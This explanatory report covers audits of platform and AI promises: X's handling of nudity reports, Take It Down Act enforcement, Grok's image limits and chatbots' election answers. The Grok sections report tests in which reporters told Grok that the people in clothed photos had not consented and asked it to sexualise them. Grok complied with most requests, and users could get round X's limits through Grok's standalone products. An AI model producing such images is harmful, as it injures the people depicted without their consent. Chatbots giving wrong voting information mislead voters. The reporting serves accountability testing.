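Both groups contained the same five pictures, so X removed 25 copies and left 25 identical ones up. It also emailed the copyright complaint to each account it suspended. X sent nothing to the other five accounts, although its policy called for a harsher penalty for them than the one it imposed for copyright infringement.

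### Whether X broke its own rule

The policy may not strictly have covered these pictures, because the women did not exist and there was no one whose consent was needed. But X could not have known this from the reports, and a real victim could have sent the same words.

X might also say that it could not verify the reports, since it allows consensual adult content and had only a claim from a new account with no photo. That would be a good reason to ask for more information or reject the reports, but the researchers got no response in three weeks. X did ask for more information when their trial copyright notice was too short. The audit is therefore good evidence that X was not applying its policy to reports like these, even if it can't prove a breach for any single picture.

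### Three ways to count the evidence

If the 50 pictures were independent of one another, chance could not plausibly explain the result. There are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 pictures out of 50. Only two of those choices, all the copyright pictures or all the others, would divide the pictures as completely as X did. If the route made no difference, the probability of a result at least this extreme (the p-value) would be about 1 in 63 trillion.

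But the researchers chose the route by account, so it makes more sense to treat the ten accounts as the units. There are 252 ways to choose five accounts out of ten, and again only two give a complete split, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. This is much less extreme but still well below the usual threshold of 0.05. The calculation assumes that every set of five accounts was equally likely to end up in the copyright group, which seems reasonable given how similar the accounts were.

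Even ten units may be too many. X handled the copyright complaints in batches, each covering one woman's pictures on five different accounts, so it may have made one decision per woman. If the five women are the units, each with one result per route, there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the results to the routes, and the p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. That is the smallest two-sided p-value this test can give with five pairs, however large the real difference is.

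The researchers calculated beforehand that 34 pictures would be enough, and used 50 to be safe. Adding more women and accounts would improve a repeat of the study more than adding copies of the same five pictures.

### Law or paperwork

The paper's lead author, Qiwei Li, concluded from the audit that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*). The audit is consistent with this, but the two routes differed in more than their legal basis.

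A copyright notice to X includes the sender's full name, street address and job, and a link to the original picture. The sender also declares under penalty of perjury that she is authorised to act for the copyright owner, and acknowledges that she may have to pay damages for knowingly misrepresenting the facts. A moderator may find such a report easier to act on, because comparing a post with a linked original takes seconds, while nobody can tell from a nude picture whether its subject consented. Different staff or software may also handle the two forms.

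Other evidence suggests that the law alone doesn't guarantee fast removal. In *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), most of the same researchers argue that the DMCA is ineffective for nonconsensual intimate images. X may be fast partly because it has practice, since it receives more than 150,000 copyright notices a year.

A better test would vary the paperwork and the law separately, with at least these four kinds of report:

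| Report | Legal duty on X | Street address and sworn statement | Link to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short report under X's policy | No | No | No |
| Policy report with the copyright details added | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Request under the Take It Down Act | Yes, since May 2026 | No | No |

The 2024 audit used only the first and third kinds of report. If X acted on the second kind but ignored the first, paperwork would explain much of the gap. If X ignored the first two and acted on the third and fourth, the law would be a much better explanation. The tester should assign the kinds of report at random and send all the reports on the same days.

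The copyright route is a poor substitute for a working nudity policy. The copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it, so a woman whose former partner took the picture can't honestly use this route. Similarly, the subject of a deepfake usually did not make it. X also passes the complainant's name and address to whoever posted the picture, who may be the person she fears.

### A new law as a natural experiment

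The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, and its rules for platforms took effect on 19 May 2026. Platforms that mainly host users' content must remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The FTC enforces these rules, and a platform can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026).

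This creates a natural experiment, because X had no federal duty to remove these pictures in 2024 and has one now. If X now removes pictures it would have ignored in 2024, the law is an obvious possible cause.

Other events at X in those two years could also explain the change, including an international outcry over sexualised images made by its chatbot Grok. The copyright route can't show whether X has become better at handling complaints in general, because the removal rate for that route was already 100%. A tester would need to compare against a type of complaint that the Act does not cover and that X had room to handle better, such as complaints about impersonation.

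The clearest test would have been to send the same reports in April 2026 and again in June. The date was public a year in advance, but nobody appears to have done this or repeated the 2024 removal test.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined the Act's passage and the May 2025 closure of MrDeepFakes, a large forum for sexual deepfakes. It used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of unaffected cases, to estimate what would have happened without these events. As its title indicates, deepfake pornography withstood both. The study came out in February 2026, three months before platforms had to remove anything, so it can't show whether the 48-hour rule works.

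### Reporting forms on sixteen services

So far, outsiders have mostly checked whether platforms have a reporting form. Indicator looked for one on 16 apps and websites three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline, it had found some way to report AI-made intimate images on every service except Apple's App Store, which had only a general "pornography" option. Apple did not respond to Indicator's questions.

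X passed this check because a user who selects "Private or non consensual content" in the app can then report the post under the Take It Down Act. Reporting was harder on Bluesky, which required people to log in even though a victim may have no account, and on Snapchat, whose app had no option that mentioned deepfakes. Meta told Indicator that it had already been compliant for several months.

Checking that a platform has a reporting form is easy, but it shows little about how the platform handles reports. X also had a form for nonconsensual nudity in 2024, and none of the 25 reports sent through it got an image removed.

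Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026), in *Mapping the Burden*, went through the reporting steps on seven platforms between February and May 2026. They found that X's own policy still referred to pictures "taken or appear to be taken" without consent and did not mention pictures that someone had created. The Act's definition matters more now, but a narrow policy could still discourage a victim who reads it before reporting. They also warn about platforms that hide a reported picture only from the person who reported it. A tester who checks only from the reporting account could mistake this for removal, so testers should also check from a separate account.

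### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC opened a complaints website on the day the rules took effect. The agency told platforms to be ready to show that they comply, for example by giving each request a number the sender can use to track it (FTC, 2026). Its chairman wrote to the heads of twelve large companies before the deadline, and the agency later sent warning letters to twelve "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photos into nude pictures.

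The agency was still inviting complaints in September (FTC, 2026, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*), but it does not appear to have brought a case against any platform. Prosecutors have already enforced the criminal part of the Act, which applies to people who post the images. A court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison for crimes that involved both real and AI-made sexual images (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*).

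The lack of cases matters for Li's argument about legal pressure. Any copyright owner can sue, and film studios and record companies have the money to do it, but enforcement of the Take It Down Act's platform rules depends on one government agency. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she expected uneven enforcement, with few consequences for platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X. If X shares that expectation, the new law may put less pressure on it than copyright law does. Advocates quoted in Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) thought it would take court cases to get companies to implement the law properly.

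Complaints to the FTC may eventually be better evidence than another audit. The Act covers requests from identifiable people whose images were published without their consent. A test picture shows either an invented person or a volunteer who agreed to the test, so X could leave it up without breaking the law. Repeating the audit could show how X treats requests that look valid, but evidence of an actual violation has to come from real victims' dated requests and tracking numbers.

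Platforms could also publish their own figures. The Act does not require this, but Pfefferkorn has asked them to include the figures in their regular transparency reports (Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*).

### Wrongful removals

A removal rate of 100% would be a bad sign if many of the requests were false. Pfefferkorn argues that the Act encourages platforms to remove everything reported, because they have only 48 hours to act, face large fines for leaving a picture up and have legal protection if they remove lawful content in good faith. She is particularly worried about false reports against trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law for himself.

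Under copyright law, someone who sends a false notice risks damages, and the person who posted the material can send a counter-notice to get it restored. The Take It Down Act has neither safeguard, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A valid request needs only a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual, and contact details. Harlan and colleagues report that the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a US helpline for victims, also criticised the lack of safeguards against false complaints.

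Harlan and colleagues nevertheless want platforms to remove a reported image first and check it afterwards. They argue that leaving a real victim's picture online does far more harm than temporarily removing a lawful one. Their argument depends on a good appeals process, which the Act does not require.

The 2024 audit shows this danger on a small scale. US copyright law generally protects only works with a human author, so the invented women's claims to own AI-made pictures were doubtful at best. X still accepted all 25 claims and suspended five accounts, despite the safeguards in copyright law, and the new law has fewer safeguards.

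A repeat of the audit should therefore measure wrongful removals too, just as a test of AI labels should include real photos. With the consent of adult performers, a tester could post lawful pictures of them, have a stranger report some of the pictures as nonconsensual, and count how many X removes. The repeat would also need different pictures for each route. In 2024, the researchers could use the same picture for both routes because X did not remove duplicates. In a trial run, it took down one copy and left another up on the same account. The Act now requires platforms to look for identical copies, so a successful report through one form could remove the pictures reported through the other.

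### The ethics of planting fake nudes

Using invented women meant that the study didn't repost pictures of real victims. The researchers ran each face through a facial-recognition service and several reverse image searches, and used only faces for which they found no match. This lowers the risk of an accidental likeness but can't remove it, since no search covers everyone. The checks also don't protect the people whose photos were used to train the AI model, and Qiwei and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect such photos without consent.

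The researchers limited the audience by using new accounts with few followers and not promoting the posts. Over three weeks, the pictures averaged about eight views each and received no likes or comments. This made the test safer but less realistic. The audit can't show whether X would respond differently to a picture that thousands of people had seen.

Moderators were harder to protect, because testing moderation may expose them to the pictures. The researchers chose X over Reddit partly because volunteers moderate much of Reddit. They also kept the number of reports small. Their 25 copyright notices added about 0.017% to X's yearly total.

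None of the moderators or viewers agreed to take part. The university's review board still classed the study as "not regulated", saying it did not involve human subjects. The researchers cite this as a reason not to rely on review boards alone for ethical guidance, and say that not everything should be an audit study.

### The legal risks for testers

A tester who copies this design faces several legal questions:

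- **The pictures.** The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, so pictures of invented adults probably fall outside it. Sexual images of children are a different matter. Creating or distributing them is illegal under US federal law and in most states even when they are synthetic, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026). The invented people must therefore look clearly adult, as the women in the audit did.
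- **The accounts.** Fake accounts can break a platform's terms of service. Qiwei and colleagues point to *Sandvig v. Barr*, in which researchers who wanted to test hiring sites with invented profiles challenged a US computer crime law and won favourable rulings. That helps against prosecution, but a platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.
- **The reports.** The copyright notices are the riskiest part of the design, because they contained invented names, random addresses and a statement under penalty of perjury. The researchers defended this as a breach of platform rules that ethical testing sometimes requires. But a false sworn statement can break the law as well as a platform's rules. A request under the Take It Down Act needs no sworn statement, so a new audit could leave the copyright route out.

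Researchers would have less need to plant pictures if platforms shared data about real ones. The EU's Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers a right to request data from large platforms. In June 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, asked X for data to help it detect tools that sexualise people's photos. X refused, saying the project was not related to the risks listed in the Act. It had rejected many other requests in the same words (AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*).

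## Grok's image limits on X and outside it

X's users can also make sexualised pictures of real people on the platform itself by asking the chatbot Grok. In January 2026, X announced limits on such pictures. Outsiders then tested Grok on X, on the Grok website and in the Grok app, and found that X had restricted some of these products much more than others.

### The announcement of 14 January 2026

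Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, the company that develops Grok. Anyone reading a thread on X can see Grok's public replies, including any pictures it makes. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to edit photos of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in sexual poses. Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to estimates reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

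X restricted image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. Three days later, the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. X announced further limits on 14 January.

The wording of X's statement matters because it names particular products. In *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images*, Diciu quotes X as saying it had "implemented technological measures to prevent the Grok account from allowing the editing" of pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". This applied to all users, including those who paid. X also said it now blocked everyone from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "via the Grok account and in Grok in X", but only where generating them was illegal.

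The Record found it confusing that X had announced both a general ban and a ban limited to certain countries. One way to reconcile them is that the first concerned editing existing photos and the second concerned generating new pictures. On that reading, the announcement covered the following:

| Product | Editing photos of real people | Generating new pictures of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | Blocked everywhere | Blocked where illegal |
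| The private chatbot inside X | Not mentioned | Blocked where illegal |
| Grok's own website and app | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The ban on editing was a voluntary commitment, although X made it under heavy pressure from governments. The second measure was closer to a promise to obey the law, and X did not list the countries where it applied.

### Fewer sexualised pictures from the public account

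In *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics compared images that Grok's public account produced before and after the first restrictions. Of 20,000 images from the week to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the figure was below 10%.

This suggests that X could restrict Grok's output. But the figure isn't a compliance rate, because it depends on both what people ask for and what Grok refuses. The public outcry may have discouraged some users from asking. The paywall also changed who could ask. Verified users made 22% of the pictures before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards.

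The paywall alone probably doesn't explain the drop. If verified users asked for the same kinds of pictures before and after the paywall, fewer than 10% of their pictures would have shown minimal attire in late December, compared with about 65% for everyone else. Such a large difference is possible but unlikely.

X may have added the safeguards shortly before announcing them, since the drop was already visible by the day of the announcement. Comparing the weeks before and after 14 January could therefore miss most of the safeguards' effect.

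### Nine reporters and two rounds of requests

Reuters tested Grok with its own requests, so it could also count how often Grok refused. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain ran the test for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*. They gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves or their colleagues and asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They also told Grok that the people in the photos had not consented.

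The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, which carries the Reuters findings, gives these results:

| Round | Requests | Sexualised images | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that they would use the image to degrade the person.

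Grok did not produce a sexualised image in 24 cases across the two rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In others it did not respond, gave a generic error message or produced a picture of someone else. Counting all 24 as refusals would probably overstate how well its safeguards worked.

Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. The numbers are compatible with chance:

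gap = 45/55 − 29/43 ≈ 14.4 percentage points

standard error = √(0.818 × 0.182/55 + 0.674 × 0.326/43) ≈ 8.8 points

95% confidence interval = 14.4 ± 1.96 × 8.8, or about −3 to +32 points

The interval includes zero, but a fall of 30 points would also fit the data, so the test does not show whether Grok improved or stayed the same. Reuters would have needed about 140 requests in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%.

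This calculation treats every request as independent, but the reporters sometimes made several requests about the same photo in one conversation. If each reporter made an equal share of the requests in both rounds, and results from the same reporter had a correlation of 0.2, the interval would widen to about −9 to +38 points.

Another weakness of the second round is that Reuters ran it five days after first asking the companies for comment, which gave xAI a chance to tighten Grok's safeguards. Neither company answered when Reuters asked what had changed between the rounds.

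The small sample sizes matter less for the simpler finding that Grok granted most of these requests. Even in the second round, the 95% confidence interval for the share it granted is about 53% to 80%, again assuming independence.

### What the rivals' refusals add

Reuters sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images and usually gave a warning about consent. The Independent does not give the number of requests. If each rival received all 55 first-round requests, the results would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 5.3%, far below Grok's 82%.

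The refusals by X's rivals show that declining these requests was feasible, but not that Grok broke a promise, because X's announcement did not bind those rivals or promise to match them.

They also do not show how well the rivals handle harmless requests. Reuters could have checked this by asking each chatbot for ordinary edits, such as a different background or a winter coat.

Meta told Reuters that its tools would not comply with requests for nonconsensual intimate imagery, and OpenAI said it had safeguards and monitored how people used its products. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not reply. X and xAI did not address detailed questions about the images, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

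### Whether X's promise covered the test

X's announcement may not have covered the reporters' requests, because its ban on editing applied only to Grok's public account and the reporters got their results from the chatbot. The Independent doesn't specify whether they used the chatbot inside X or in xAI's own products. The reporters found that the public account was no longer producing sexualised images on the same scale.

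If the reporters used Grok inside X, the restriction based on local law might have applied. But they did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, which US laws such as the Take It Down Act might cover. In Britain, sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent was already illegal, but creating one became illegal only on 6 February, after both rounds of testing. The 82% figure is therefore strong evidence about Grok's safeguards, but it only weakly supports the claim that X broke its promise.

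Using reporters' own photos avoided involving strangers. The people in the photos had agreed to take part, so Grok's only evidence of a lack of consent was the reporters' false statements that they had not. The test fairly measures whether Grok acts on a clear warning, but it can't show how often Grok would detect a lack of consent without being told.

The photos may also have been unrepresentative, because six of the nine reporters were men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test by a reporter at The Verge, a technology news site, who asked Grok to remove clothing from photos of himself. Grok did so in the chatbot inside X, on the standalone website and in the app. Engadget thought that Grok might have stopped doing this to women, so Reuters' overall rates could overstate the rate for women, who had been the main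 targets.

In The Verge's test, Grok granted the request in all three products, so there was no gap between them. X's announcement had referred to "real people", with no exception for men, but its ban on editing didn't cover any of these products.

### Grok's own website and app

The clearest difference was between Grok's public account and the products outside X. After the announcement, the Guardian's journalists uploaded photos of fully clothed women to the standalone tool, Grok Imagine, and asked it to put the women in bikinis. It made short videos of them undressing. Diciu reports that the journalists could also post this material on X with no sign of moderation.

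X had not promised to restrict the standalone tool, so the videos themselves did not breach its announcement. The posts on X are harder to reconcile with the announcement, which also claimed "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity and unwanted sexual content, and with X's rules, which apply to AI-made posts regardless of which tool made them. A few unmoderated posts can't show how often X would miss such material, but they show that people could get around a limit on one product by using another and posting the result on X.

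AI Forensics found even more explicit material outside X. On 7 January, it reported with the magazine WIRED that people were using Grok's website to make images and videos with full nudity and sexual acts. On 20 January, it said people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals. It also examined 2,000 users' conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Like the figures for the public account, this finding describes what people made, not what share of requests Grok refused.

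The gap between the products is better evidence of what Musk's companies could do than the rivals' refusals are. Technical differences might explain part of the gap, since the companies could have put a filter around the public account without changing the underlying model. But they could presumably have added filters elsewhere too. xAI also had a commercial reason not to block all sexual content, having introduced a "Spicy Mode" in August 2025 that let users make adult content on Grok's website. This could explain why the site allowed nudity, but not why it allowed sexualised images of real people without their consent.

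xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a different pledge that may cover all of Grok's products. AI Forensics points out that signatories commit to identifying risks from nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It asked the EU's AI Office to investigate whether xAI had done so. Image tests alone couldn't show whether xAI had identified these risks, because a company can identify a risk and still fail to prevent it.

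### Public pictures in February and March

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happened on Grok's public account after the announcement. Between 19 February and 27 March, the researchers used ten accounts to collect about two million public conversations with Grok. They could analyse 50,041 of the conversations in which Grok had made an image.

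An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where someone had explicitly requested a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the full set. In 57 of those, the user claimed to be the person pictured, and excluding them lowers the rate to 2.94%. The researchers could not verify consent in the remaining cases either, but most of them probably involved images of someone else made without permission.

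A rate of 3% would mean about 30,000 such conversations for every million in which Grok made an image. The cases continued throughout the five weeks, and on one day the rate exceeded 6%. Nine users accounted for about a fifth of the cases, which suggests that X could have prevented many of them by acting against its most persistent users.

Unlike the tests outside X, this study examined a product named in the announcement. It is therefore much better evidence that X's measures did not fully prevent what X said they would. Some cases may not contradict the announcement, because the researchers also counted sexualised changes to a person's pose or body, while X had mentioned only revealing clothing.

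The 3% is not comparable with Reuters' 82% or 67%. Reuters divided the number of sexualised images by the number of requests for them. Fontana and colleagues divided it by all conversations in which Grok made an image, most of which did not involve undressing anyone. Their sample also left out requests that Grok refused without making an image, so it cannot show how often the safeguards worked.

The figures of 53% for December and 3% for March also don't show how much the problem changed, because they measure different things. AI Forensics counted everyone in minimal attire, including people who might have been invented or might have consented, while Fontana and colleagues looked for explicit requests to sexualise a real person. The March figure may also be slightly too low, because they couldn't retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those for breaking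 its rules.

Months after the announcement, WIRED returned to Grok's website, reviewed hundreds of public links and found dozens of highly sexualised, nonconsensual images and videos, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some had appeared on X only days earlier. But the website did not show when users had made them, so the review tested what Grok still hosted, not necessarily what it would still generate.

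No one appears to have published a repeat of Reuters' test on later versions of Grok. A good retest would send the same photos of consenting volunteers to the public account, the private chatbot and the standalone products on the same day. It would include equal numbers of men and women, and some harmless requests for comparison.

### How regulators responded

Some governments acted on the announcement before anyone had thoroughly tested the changes. Ofcom called it "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would assess the changes carefully, then opened an investigation into X on 26 January. In the US, California's attorney general ordered X and Grok on 16 January to stop generating nonconsensual explicit images, and 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images.

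British law had a gap similar to the one in X's announcement. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February, the day Reuters published its results, that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers content that users share with one another, but generally not pictures that a chatbot makes in a private conversation without searching the internet. The UK's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation into both X and xAI the same day.

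Ofcom also ran its own test, a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom announced the audit for February and March and said its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. Ofcom can combine such a test with legally binding demands for company records, which journalists cannot make. In its October update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and said it was still gathering evidence, but did not give the audit's results.

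Experts disagree about whether the EU's Digital Services Act covers Grok outside X. AI Forensics argued in January that the Act did not cover Grok's website and apps, so the companies could keep harmful features available there while restricting them on X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok's three variants. She concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its assessments of risks to society. None of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok.

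The European Commission had not resolved its case by 3 December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

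## Election answers from chatbots and from developer interfaces

A promise about election information is easy to test if it specifies what the user should see, such as a link to an official website. Deciding where to test it is harder, because a company's app and its API can answer the same question differently. Many large tests use APIs because researchers can send them thousands of questions automatically.

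### What the companies promised

Before the 2024 US presidential election, four large developers described how their products would handle questions about voting. The table is based on two articles from the investigative news site Proof News, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) and its follow-up, *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*.

| Company | Date | Promise |
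|---|---|---|
| Google | December 2023 | Restrict the election questions that its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) and its AI search answers would respond to |
| OpenAI | January 2024 | Not misrepresent voting processes, and direct ChatGPT users with "certain procedural" questions to CanIVote.org |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | Show users of its chatbot Claude a pop-up that sends them to TurboVote.org for voting information |
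| Meta | Early 2024 | Direct users of its chatbot Meta AI to authoritative information |

Meta's entry comes from a spokesperson's replies to Proof News, so it is closer to a description than a promise. OpenAI gave no start date, and Anthropic said only that its pop-up would arrive in "the next few weeks".

The AI Elections Accord adds little here because it dealt with deceptive audio, video and images, so a chatbot that gives someone the wrong polling place in writing does not breach it. Follow-ups of the accord have had little to measure because it set no way to gauge progress. Some of the practices have outlasted it. Tech Policy Press reports in a comparison of company policies for the 2026 midterms that Google applies its SynthID watermark to all its generative products.

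### Twenty-six questions through APIs

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, ran the first well-known test in January 2024. More than 40 election officials and AI experts sent five models 26 questions that a voter might ask, using the models' APIs, and worked in teams to rate each of the 130 answers.

Teams of raters, by majority, judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful and 38% incomplete. GPT-4 did best. Claude was wrong nearly half the time, and Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were wrong more than 60% of the time. None of the five correctly explained that Texas bars voters from wearing a MAGA hat at the polls. All five gave inaccurate answers about how to register in Nevada, and four wrongly stated that registration closes weeks before the election. Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar,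 pointed out that someone who got this answer close to election day and believed it would never have voted.

The results counted most directly against OpenAI. GPT-4's answers never mentioned CanIVote.org and wrongly implied that people with felony convictions in Nevada had to apply to regain their voting rights. Anthropic had not yet made its promise at the time of the test.

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, told Proof News that using APIs made the analysis "meaningless". He said Llama 2 was a model for developers and the public would use Meta AI. When Meta put the same questions to Meta AI, most answers directed users to information from state election authorities. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic said its pop-up would not appear in the API because of "functionality", though it was looking for a way to add something similar.

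Roberts was right that the test couldn't show whether Meta AI kept Meta's promise. But calling it "meaningless" is an overstatement, because the public used Llama 2 through other companies' chatbots, such as Perplexity Labs and Poe. Meta's guide for developers building on the model did not mention elections.

### The same questions in the apps

In March 2024, Proof News repeated part of the test on the free versions of four chatbots. It asked each chatbot six questions that it had already sent to the companies as examples of questions their models had got wrong.

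| Chatbot | Promised response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Link to authoritative information | Linked to a USA.gov page every time |
| Gemini | Decline to answer | Suggested a Google search every time |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | Link to CanIVote.org | Never gave the link |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Link to TurboVote.org | Never gave the link |

The retest supports Meta's and Google's objection to the API test. Both companies had put safeguards in their apps, and the API test had missed them.

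It also removed that excuse for OpenAI. ChatGPT did not give the link even when asked "Where do I vote?", OpenAI's own example of a question its policy would cover. OpenAI did not respond to Proof News. Anthropic said "a couple of bugs" had delayed its pop-up, thereby admitting that the safeguard was not yet working. Because Anthropic's timetable was loose, it is hard to say exactly when the company broke its promise.

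Six questions are too few to estimate these rates precisely. By the formula for zero successes, ChatGPT could have given the link up to 39% of the time and still missed all six, and Meta AI and Gemini could have failed up to 39% of the time and still passed all six. The companies had also seen the questions in advance, which makes ChatGPT's and Claude's failures look worse and Meta AI's and Gemini's success less impressive.

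ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions better in their apps than they had through the API. Both apps correctly explained the Texas rule on campaign clothing, for example. However, Proof News had tested GPT-4 through the API and the older GPT-3.5 in the app, and Anthropic had released Claude 3 between the two tests. The improvement could therefore have come from safeguards in the apps, from different models or from chance.

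### Gemini's safeguards in Germany

AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes a much larger test conducted before three German state elections in September 2024. The researchers wrote 817 prompts on 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions, and collected 598,717 responses from four models between late July and the end of September.

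Through the API, 45% of Gemini's answers were inaccurate before the elections in Thuringia and Saxony, and 60% before the one in Brandenburg. In a browser, the Gemini chatbot blocked election questions so effectively that AlgorithmWatch thought ordinary users would not see these errors. Google had pledged this for its chatbot and its search answers. AlgorithmWatch asked why Google did not apply the same safeguards to an API with such a high error rate, and whether other products built on Gemini might have the same problem.

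AlgorithmWatch could automate its questions to only one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot, which blocked about 35% of election questions in August. AlgorithmWatch reported its findings to the companies after the first two elections. When it tested again before the third, Copilot blocked about 80%. The blocking was uneven, with a rate of only 2% for some prompts about parties and candidates. AlgorithmWatch saw no such change at Google or OpenAI.

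### Tests before the 2026 midterms

By 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude had become more willing to answer questions about the midterms (Nix 2026, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*). So testers had to check whether the answers were correct, instead of whether the chatbot declined or gave a particular link.

Anthropic published results from testing two of its models on more than 600 prompts it wrote about the midterms. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of the prompts and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. A search makes a current answer more likely, but these figures do not show how many answers were correct.

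*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), tested six models in June 2026 with web search on, using questions about voting in ten states. Of the English answers to ordinary voters' questions, 12% were outdated or inaccurate and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64%. The average across all six models was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

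De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the models through APIs, which they warn may lack the election safeguards in the companies' apps. Meta offered no comparable API, so analysts typed the questions into the Meta AI chatbot by hand. Meta AI had the lowest score in English, at 61%, and twice gave the wrong date for election day. Because the method differed, its score can't be strictly compared with the other five, but Meta could not dismiss this result the way it had dismissed the 2024 test.

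For *AI and Elections* (2026), the election policy group States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers as voters see them. It found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, but none in 402 answers from January and February 2026. These results are compatible with the 12% found in June, because States United asked about three states in its second round, while de la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute.

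ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its answers in the second round, but in 88% of its answers about the nearest polling place. Google's answers mentioned the official site 56% of the time until early February, when Google began replacing its written answers to many election questions with lists of links. In spot checks, States United found that Google still wrote summaries on other subjects. A test completed in January would have covered a product that many voters no longer saw in March.

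The largest test covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two kinds of AI answer in Google Search. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test and took the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. A third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

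NPR covered the test in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Meta had made a similar objection in 2024, but this time the nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on the web interface. If so, inactive safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. The best way to settle the dispute would be to publish answers to the same questions from both interfaces on the same day. Microsoft did not blame the method and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

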